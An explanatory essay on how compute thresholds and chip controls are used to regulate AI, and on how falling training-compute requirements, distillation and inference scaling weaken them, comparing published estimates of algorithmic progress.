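# How algorithmic efficiency and inference scaling erode compute-based governance of AI

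## What is compute-based governance, and what does it assume?

Compute-based governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing power that developers use to build and run it. Governments count arithmetic operations, or the chips that perform them, and impose legal duties or prohibitions based on the count. The European Union and three American states use such a count to decide which AI models deserve special oversight, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Regulators can count operations and chips long before anyone can tell how capable or dangerous a new model will be.

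### FLOP, training and inference

Compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, while the compute behind a model is a total number of FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second would then be the car's speed.

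The compute totals involved are very large. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several American laws. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

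A language model consists of many numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During a training run, computers feed the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the software measures the error (the "loss") and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This long first stage is called pre-training. It is followed by shorter stages, together called post-training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay the same, and the computer performs new calculations for every token the model reads or writes.

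The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.

The guidelines on general-purpose AI that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025 include an annex on this calculation. The news site PPC Land reports one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

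6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 130 times below the EU's main threshold of 10^25 and 1,300 times below the American figure of 10^26. A model ten times larger, with 38 billion parameters, would have to be trained on about 44 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their rated speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours of work on Nvidia H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their rated speed. According to PPC Land, providers may use either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size matters little compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

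There is less agreement about what to include in the total. California, New York and Illinois count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original training run. A recital in the EU AI Act also mentions the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the known statistical relationships between compute and performance describe pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and developers fine-tune the same model many times. The second reason is weaker now. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Heim and Koessler also acknowledge that post-training enhancements can improve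 a model by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so post-training that adds little to the total can still make a model much more capable.

### Thresholds and chip controls

Compute-based rules are either compute thresholds or chip controls. Compute thresholds impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, measured in FLOP. Chip controls restrict who may buy advanced processors, based on the processors' technical performance. A threshold applies to each model separately, while a chip control limits a buyer's total computing power, whether the buyer uses it for training or inference.

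President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold. It required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to report how they protected the parameters from theft, and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that no model on the market had reached that figure at the time. Grok 3 became the first to pass it in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The American threshold therefore began as a guess about the next generation of models. Erben and colleagues think the drafters of the European threshold of 10^25 probably wanted to capture models as capable as the best of their day.

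State legislators kept the US compute threshold. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, combined the threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, dropped the cost test and added a second tier for companies with large revenues. New York and Illinois then adopted nearly the same definitions.

| Rule | Line in training FLOP | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
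|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10^25 | Providers of general-purpose models; the law presumes systemic risk, and the provider may rebut this | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | "Frontier developers", with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Above 10^26 | The same two tiers; academic research at accredited New York universities is exempt | Takes effect January 2027 |
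| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | The same two tiers, with annual outside audits for the upper one | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Above 10^26 | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, and an upper tier much like the states' | Federal discussion draft of June 2026 |

A European provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It can avoid these obligations by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than roughly a third of the original training compute, according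 to the law firm Slaughter and May. A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose (Sayssa, 2025, *Training compute*).

The state laws mainly require disclosure. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Illinois was the first state to require that an independent auditor check compliance each year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*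 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

Unlike the Commission, regulators under these laws cannot extend the rules to models below the compute threshold. The definition that the California Department of Technology must review every year rests on compute alone, so a foundation model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside the law whatever it can do. The revenue test also ignores capability, so a small company with an extremely capable model above 10^26 FLOP would have to provide the basic report but not a risk framework.

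Nothing has passed at the federal level. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate model development, while carrying over most of their content. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals that would go further and set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before the release of an advanced model.

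### Why regulators chose compute

The main argument for basing rules on training compute is that regulators can get an estimate of it before training starts, whereas capability tests require a trained model. Developers can calculate the estimate from their plans using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. They already have reason to do so carefully, because a large run uses tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. A rule based on training compute can therefore take effect during training, for example by requiring strong security for a valuable model before it is finished.

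Outsiders can check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can report both without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Erben and colleagues add that regulators could ask for both the hardware estimate and the formula estimate and investigate when the two diverge. They are less hopeful about undeclared runs. The EU AI Act does not clearly give the authorities access to cloud providers' records, and they conclude that comprehensive verification would probably need new legal frameworks or international agreements.

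Training compute also rises with spending, so a threshold can spare small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. These figures are underestimates because they assume a low rental price for chips and leave out salaries, experiments and failed attempts. Even so, few universities or start-ups could pay the larger sum. But the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with less money.

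Finally, compute is hard to game. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark, and so stay below a capability threshold, without making the product much worse. If it cuts training compute but uses the same methods and data, it gets a worse model. This argument assumes that algorithms stay the same. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms will reduce the compute a given capability requires, but they class this as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion. That distinction matters for judging a company's conduct, but the model can fall below the compute threshold in either case.

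### A first filter

Compute's main academic defenders do not present it as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations that makes it "a very crude proxy for risk": more training compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. The first link is the best supported, because researchers have found regular relationships between compute and loss, known as scaling laws, that hold across models of very different sizes. The second link is less regular, because larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks and some abilities seem to arrive in jumps. The third depends heavily on circumstances outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies.

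They conclude that a threshold should work as a first filter, picking out a small group of models for notification, testing and risk assessment. The test results should then determine which safety measures the developer must take. Some precautions could apply from the start, provided regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues agree, calling the threshold a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Other fields of regulation use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the systemic risks they create.

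A cruder measure should therefore trigger lighter duties. The state laws fit this principle reasonably well, since a developer covered by mistake mostly has to publish documents. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Mistakes would matter more under a licensing law that relied on compute alone to select models, because they could delay a harmless product or let a dangerous one out without review.

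The filter argument is a much stronger answer to the objection that compute thresholds catch harmless models than to the objection that they miss dangerous ones. Further testing can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but a dangerous model below it won't be tested unless the law has another way to cover it, as the EU's does. Even a modest role for compute therefore rests on the substantial assumption that capability and risk track the quantity of compute closely enough, and for long enough, for a FLOP threshold or a limit on chips to keep separating the models that matter from the rest.

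How closely compute must track capability depends on the purpose of the rule. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, and advised raising the European threshold to 10^26 for that reason. This requires only a rough match between the largest training runs and the most capable models. A rule meant to catch every model that could, say, help someone build a biological weapon works only if the compute needed for that ability stays roughly constant, or if regulators lower the threshold as it falls.

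Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened. They wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

Three developments weaken the assumption. Better algorithms and data keep lowering the training compute needed for a given capability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer reproduce much of the stronger model's ability with far less training compute of its own. Inference scaling improves performance by using more compute on each task when the model runs, which a threshold on training compute does not count.

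## How fast is the training compute needed for a given capability falling?

The best-known estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, a developer who needed 10^25 FLOP would need a third as much a year later and a ninth as much after two years. Other estimates range from about 1.6× to 60× a year, and the two ends of that range call for very different rules. A tenfold fall, the gap between the American and European thresholds, would take nearly five years at 1.6× but less than seven months at 60×.

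Researchers call the fall in training compute needed for a given capability "algorithmic progress". A method with a fivefold efficiency gain lets a developer reach the same capability with a fifth of the FLOP. Multiplying a model's actual training compute by this gain gives its "effective compute". The term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, because most estimates also capture better training data, and some researchers prefer "software progress".

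### Two ways to measure it

The simpler method starts from a fixed capability level, usually a score on a set of benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models). The researcher lists the models that have reached that level, keeps those that used less training compute than any earlier model on the list, and fits a line to their training compute over time. The slope of the line is the rate of progress. Anson Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI.

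Every model on the graph needs a release date, a capability score and an estimate of its training compute. Many companies do not publish their compute, and models reach the top of benchmarks so quickly that few benchmarks cover a long period. A trend line may therefore rest on three or four models, and one unusual pair can badly distort it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about equally well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold improvement every month, or about 240 million-fold a year. Each line also starts with the first model to reach its capability level. If that model used far more training compute than necessary, the next ordinary model looks like a breakthrough in efficiency.

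The other method fits a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the equation

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer needs e^(Δb/k) times less compute for the same capability.

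This method uses more of the data, but k is in an exponent, so a small error in k changes the estimate a lot. With Δb at 0.3, a k of 0.20 gives 4.5× a year and a k of 0.12 gives 12×. k is hard to estimate because developers increased their compute and improved their methods over the same years, and a regression can attribute the resulting gains to either.

Parker Whitfill found a related fault in an earlier model of Ho's. That model made software quality depend only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good algorithms and data. Laboratories differ in both, which can bias the estimate in either direction. If the laboratories that use the most compute also have the best methods, the regression attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute and understates algorithmic progress. If models trained with little compute enter the data set only when their methods are unusually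 good, the regression overstates it. Ho accepts the criticism in the Epoch AI review, where he writes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated.

### Estimates from released models

The figure of 3× comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is 2.7× a year, usually rounded up to 3×. Their 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year. Ho has since recalculated the interval with newer data, and it is now much wider, at 1.5× to 64× a year. The estimate is best treated as historical, because it covers only pre-training and its data stop before the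 first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

In late 2025, Aaron Scher fitted lines through more recent models and got much higher estimates. His median slope across capability levels was 16× a year, and the weighted average was about 60×. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, uses 60× as the top of its range. The median is the safer figure, because one capability level had a slope of 30,000× a year, which raised the average. Scher's overall guess, which also draws on other evidence, was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

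Scher measured catch-up progress, meaning how much less training compute later developers need to match an existing capability. Frontier progress is how much further a leading developer could get with the same compute by using better methods. Catch-up is usually easier because the follower knows the goal is reachable, can often read how others reached it, and can train on the outputs of the model it is trying to match.

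The Rosetta Stone paper comes closer to measuring frontier progress. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale so they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share training methods and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

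That average hides a good deal of disagreement. The first two Llama generations give 5× and 4×, while Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the authors cannot explain the difference. They put the whole range at 1× to 50×. They also tried other methods on the same capability scores:

| Method | Central estimate per year |
|---|---|
| k estimated from all models instead of the Llama generations | 2.7× |
| k estimated from the Llama generations | 6× |
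| Lines through the cheapest models at each level | 10× (single levels from 2× to 400×) |
| Ordinary regression on compute and release date | 20× |

The estimate in the first row is probably too low. Later models had both more compute and better training methods, so a slope fitted across all of them attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. The same problem could affect the estimate in the last row. Even so, one team using one set of capability scores got annual rates that differ more than sevenfold depending on the estimation method, which is reason enough to be cautious about any single number in this field.

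Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is that the training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He admits that he might give a different number on another day. He bases his claim of "several times per year" on different methods, which all indicate that rapid progress is possible, and on individual comparisons. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From that pair and the scaling of other GPT models, Ho estimates a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

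### Estimates from small experiments

Researchers can avoid much of the guesswork by running old and new methods themselves. This gives them exact compute figures and lets them hold other factors constant, but they can afford to train only small models.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a set loss as quickly as possible, using fixed data and eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every record comes with its code and training curves. The gain over GPT-2-style training from 2019 was about 30× by 2026, or 1.6× a year. Gundlach also found that nearly all the time saved came from using fewer FLOP. Faster software contributed a factor of only 1.1 during the competition, so counting FLOP would have missed very little of the progress.

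By design, the 1.6× figure excludes improvements in data. When Gundlach added a rough allowance for better data and better use of it, the total rose to about 300×, or 2.2× a year. But some speedrun tricks may work only at that size or for that target, which would make 1.6× too high for models in general.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026 on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes a second experiment, which also varied the training data. It combined a published model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public text collection from each of those years, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those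 of 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year.

That joint rate amounts to only about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives 44×. Evidently, the gains do not simply multiply when a developer adopts them together. The post lists reasons why its rate is lower than 3×: the models are small, many recent improvements help only in large models or with long texts, and its experiments included neither synthetic data nor data written by experts for training.

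### Does the rate depend on scale?

The low figures from small experiments and the higher ones from released models could both be right if improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They set out to identify which inventions had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, the gain implied by the 2024 estimate.

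The first experiments were ablations, which remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. The model tested was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function, the simple formula that a network applies to its intermediate results, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the text cut it by a factor of 1.44. Two changes each cut it by a factor of 1.87: moving the step that keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range, and using a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments made less than 5% difference.

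Gundlach and colleagues undid four improvements at once to recreate something like the original 2017 transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would predict a difference of 3.43×, but they measured 1.33×. They also tested the LSTM, the leading language-model design before the transformer, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. Moving from the LSTM to the modern transformer cut the training compute needed by a factor of 6.3. Even after adding generous estimates from other studies for inventions they had not tested, they could explain less than 100× of the 22,000× gain.

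So they trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = A × (training compute)^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α, which is how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows, was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the gap between the designs widens with scale. The transformer's advantage was 6.3× at about 10^15 FLOP and 26× at about 3 × 10^16. Setting the two curves equal shows that the advantage grows roughly as the transformer's training compute to the power 0.39, so every tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

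They identified one other scale-dependent improvement. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers spend most of any additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers working on the Chinchilla model corrected this and recommended increasing both equally. The correction matters little for small runs, but at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP it reduces the compute needed by a factor of nearly 10.

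Extending the curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the 2025 frontier on the paper's trend line, gives a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer contributes a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of nearly 10, which together make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. From 2012 to 2023 the total gain is 6,930×, or 2.23× a year, within a factor of about three of the earlier figure of 22,000×.

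If this is right, much of what earlier studies recorded as a steady stream of inventions was the growing benefit of two changes as developers enlarged their training runs. A developer who stayed at 10^15 FLOP would have gained about 6× from the same change of design, so how much a developer benefits from progress depends partly on the scale of its training runs.

The weak point is the extrapolation. Ho notes in the Epoch AI review that the largest transformer runs used about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs less than 10^17, so the result for 10^23 extends the curves by five orders of magnitude. The scale dependence might change over that range. In a revised version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues lower the total for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930× to 3,360× and test how much it depends on the slopes. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding fixed the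 loss measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

That range is very wide, but over eleven years it amounts to only 1.75× to 2.6× a year, so the annual rate is much more robust than the total. A harsher version of the test, which also changes the predicted losses inside the measured range, gives a total of 17× to 2.16 million×, or about 1.3× to 3.8× a year.

The gap might also partly reflect tuning, since engineers spent years learning how to scale transformers and never made a comparable effort with LSTMs. The paper cites earlier experiments on speech models in which transformers also had the steeper curve, and others on mixed designs that found little difference.

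Scale dependence also seems to be uncommon. Gundlach found no clear scale dependence in the speedrun, where recent improvements helped models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters about equally. The effect may be confined to a few large changes in design or practice, whose timing nobody can plan. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency measurements at several scales among the data that researchers still need.

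### Why the figures differ

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | Data and model recipes, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 61 months |
| Gundlach | Small models at fixed data and size | 1.6× | 58 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gain over the LSTM, extrapolated to the frontier | 2.23× | 34 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 28 months |
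| Ho and colleagues | Models at the capability frontier | 6× | 15 months |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 12 months |
| Scher's overall guess (2025) | Catch-up progress | 20× | 9 months |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates measure. The three lowest rates leave out post-training, and the two lowest come from tiny models. The highest includes every shortcut available to a developer catching up with a known model. Such a developer can improve faster than the field as a whole, so 20× for catch-up and 6× at the frontier could both be true.

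The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger modern transformers, each with a "mixture of experts" design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The series involves no new inventions, yet its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, because larger models gain more from the transformer's steeper curve. The same series is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so its growth rate against that baseline is zero. A rate of progress therefore needs a stated baseline, and a high rate measured against an obsolete design is a poor guide to how fast the compute needed to train today's models will fall.

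The contribution of data is harder to determine. Beren Millidge argued in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data accounts for most of the progress not explained by growth in compute. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often synthetic text that targets the skills they want. The experiment with yearly recipes and text collections supports this for small models, where better data saved about three times as much compute as better model design did. Its write-up adds that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text, and that new designs may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

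Gundlach interprets similar evidence differently. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset ten or more times, while later replications used fresh text and a better balance between data and model size. Some of the apparent gain from better data would therefore come from using data well. Gundlach estimates that quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, contributed a gain of 2× to 4× over the period. This account seems more careful for general language ability, though Gundlach agrees that data explains more of the progress on specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

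This dispute also explains part of the gap between experiments and observations. Researchers who compare models by loss have to use the same text for all of them, because comparing losses on different texts means little. Their results therefore exclude most of the progress in data, which comparisons of benchmark scores include.

Post-training can make estimates of the fall too low or too high. The 2024 estimate excludes post-training, so it misses the gains from reasoning models, which Ho and Arden Berg estimated were equivalent to roughly ten times more training compute on some science and mathematics tests. Later estimates use scores that reflect post-training but often count only pre-training compute, because companies publish little about the rest. This omission makes the fall look faster than it is. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, so part of the compute saved in training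 is instead spent at inference.

Benchmark scores may also overstate the capabilities of newer models if developers train with particular tests in mind. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that the leading laboratories report with benchmarks that they do not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, a difference too small to rule out chance. The frontier advances by about 0.55 units a year. If the bias were real and confined to newer models, it would still matter, because at the paper's average k it equals about a factor of two in compute.

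Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes points out that three well-known figures, all between 3× and 4× a year, measure different things. Two concern training, while the third comes from the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats a similar match between training and inference figures as a reason to pool them. Byrnes's position is stronger, because a developer can lower the price of inference by training a model for longer, which raises the training compute.

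### Which figure suits which rule

A rule meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should be based on the catch-up rate. It has to account for the route to the ability that takes the least compute, including post-training and the use of other models' outputs. Ho's 10× a year is a reasonable central figure and Scher's 20× a reasonable stress test. If developers first reach the ability with 10^26 FLOP, two years later they would need 10^24 at 10× a year and 2.5 × 10^23 at 20×. A regulator who had assumed 3× would have set the threshold at about 10^25, eleven times too high if the true rate was 10×. Setting the threshold too low would bring in harmless models, but testing can clear them, so there is good reason to lean towards the faster rates.

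The frontier rate measures only how much more capable a model trained with the same compute will be next year. A regulator estimating how capable models trained at a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP will be in 2028 could assume that pre-training efficiency improves 3× to 6× a year and allow separately for post-training gains. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, better methods would add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, a little over half of the frontier's total advance.

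Erben and colleagues recommend a rule that aims only to pick out the 10 or 20 most advanced models. Such a rule depends on the size of the leading training runs, not on either rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.2× a year in the compute behind frontier models, so the rule's threshold would have to rise too, even as the compute needed for any fixed ability falls.

*The Closing Window* warns that continued progress could eventually let someone train a catastrophically dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster, or even on a single consumer chip. The small experiments are most useful for estimating how soon this could happen. If the largest savings appear only in large runs, it will take longer than the frontier rates imply, and the experiments' 1.6× to 2.2× a year is a better guide to what a small operator can gain in pre-training from scratch. These lower rates do not apply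 to an operator who can start from a published model or train on a stronger model's outputs.

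## Do efficiency gains help the leading developers or those behind them?

Better algorithms help both the leading developers and those behind them. A method that halves the training compute needed for a given capability lets a small developer reach that capability sooner. A large developer can use the same method to train a more capable model on its existing budget. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the first effect the access effect and the second the performance effect. They argue that capabilities can spread widely while the leading developers keep their lead.

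### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues start from the money a developer spends on training compute:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into FLOP and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts FLOP into performance and improves with algorithms. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

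Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier, secondary actors have moderate budgets, and compute-limited actors include academics and individuals. If an ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, the large investors reach it first, the secondary actors reach it some time later, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then, the large investors' budgets buy even better performance.

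The Rosetta Stone paper models capability as k × log(training compute) + b, which explains why the leading developers' advantage can last. Better methods raise b for everyone, so the gap between two developers depends only on the ratio of their compute. With the paper's average k of 0.168, a leader with 1,000 times a follower's compute is ahead by 0.168 × ln(1,000), or about 1.16 units, which is roughly two years of progress at the frontier. As b keeps rising, this gap stays the same, but the follower eventually passes any fixed level of capability, including any level at which a model becomes dangerous.

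This simple version assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that developers can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop each assumption in turn. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, both of which widen the gap. Publishing a model's parameters (its "weights") narrows the gap because followers can then use the model without training it, and stealing the weights does the same for the thief.

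Leaders can also run out of room to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later efficiency gains mostly helped others catch up. But a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal in a direct contest such as high-speed trading.

The claim that large investors are the first to discover dangerous abilities applies mainly to general-purpose models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. A specialised biological tool could therefore be dangerous even if it was trained with too little compute to be covered by oversight of large training runs.

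### How long defenders have

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period". Developers and governments can use this period to test the leading models, share what they find and prepare defences. Companies could use their stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones. Governments could tighten controls on the other things an attacker needs, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders.

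If followers train their own models on a constant amount of compute, the length of this period is

years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(annual fall in compute needed)

A follower with 1% of the leader's training compute would need about four years to match the leader's current capabilities if algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, two years at 10×, and 13 or 14 months at 60×.

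Published weights can make the period much shorter. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. It also found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Even so, a government that planned its defences around the cost of training would probably have months rather than the years it expected.

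A lead in capability does not guarantee a defence either. A very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. Where attackers have this advantage, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the spread of the capability itself. They also point out that efficiency keeps improving during a pause at the frontier, so the number of actors who would have to take part keeps growing.

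### The argument that the lead will shrink

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that each further increase in compute improves a model by less, so even enormously higher spending will eventually give a model little advantage over "meek" models, which are trained on a small, fixed budget.

In their calculation, two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One keeps that budget forever, while the other increases it 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit from hardware that delivers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and from algorithms that multiply effective compute by 2.8. The loss follows a published scaling law:

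loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × (effective compute)^(−0.155)

The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the large developer's 14-fold. After t years the difference in loss is

gap = 0.85 × [3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

Both terms shrink towards zero, but the large developer's shrinks faster, so the gap widens at first. It peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and then narrows. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the large developer is then spending about 340,000 times as much. After twenty years it is about 0.01. Spending could not grow for that long, since the last training run would cost more than $100 trillion, but assuming that it does favours the leader. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older scaling law whose exponent is 0.057, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

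A bigger uncertainty is that loss may not measure what people care about. When Gundlach and colleagues translated loss into MMLU scores, the gap again grew and then closed. But the leader stays ahead for longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. They also acknowledge that reinforcement learning and synthetic data could teach skills that predicting human text does not require. A tiny difference in average loss might also hide a large difference in ability, because only a small share of text depends on a skill such as arithmetic.

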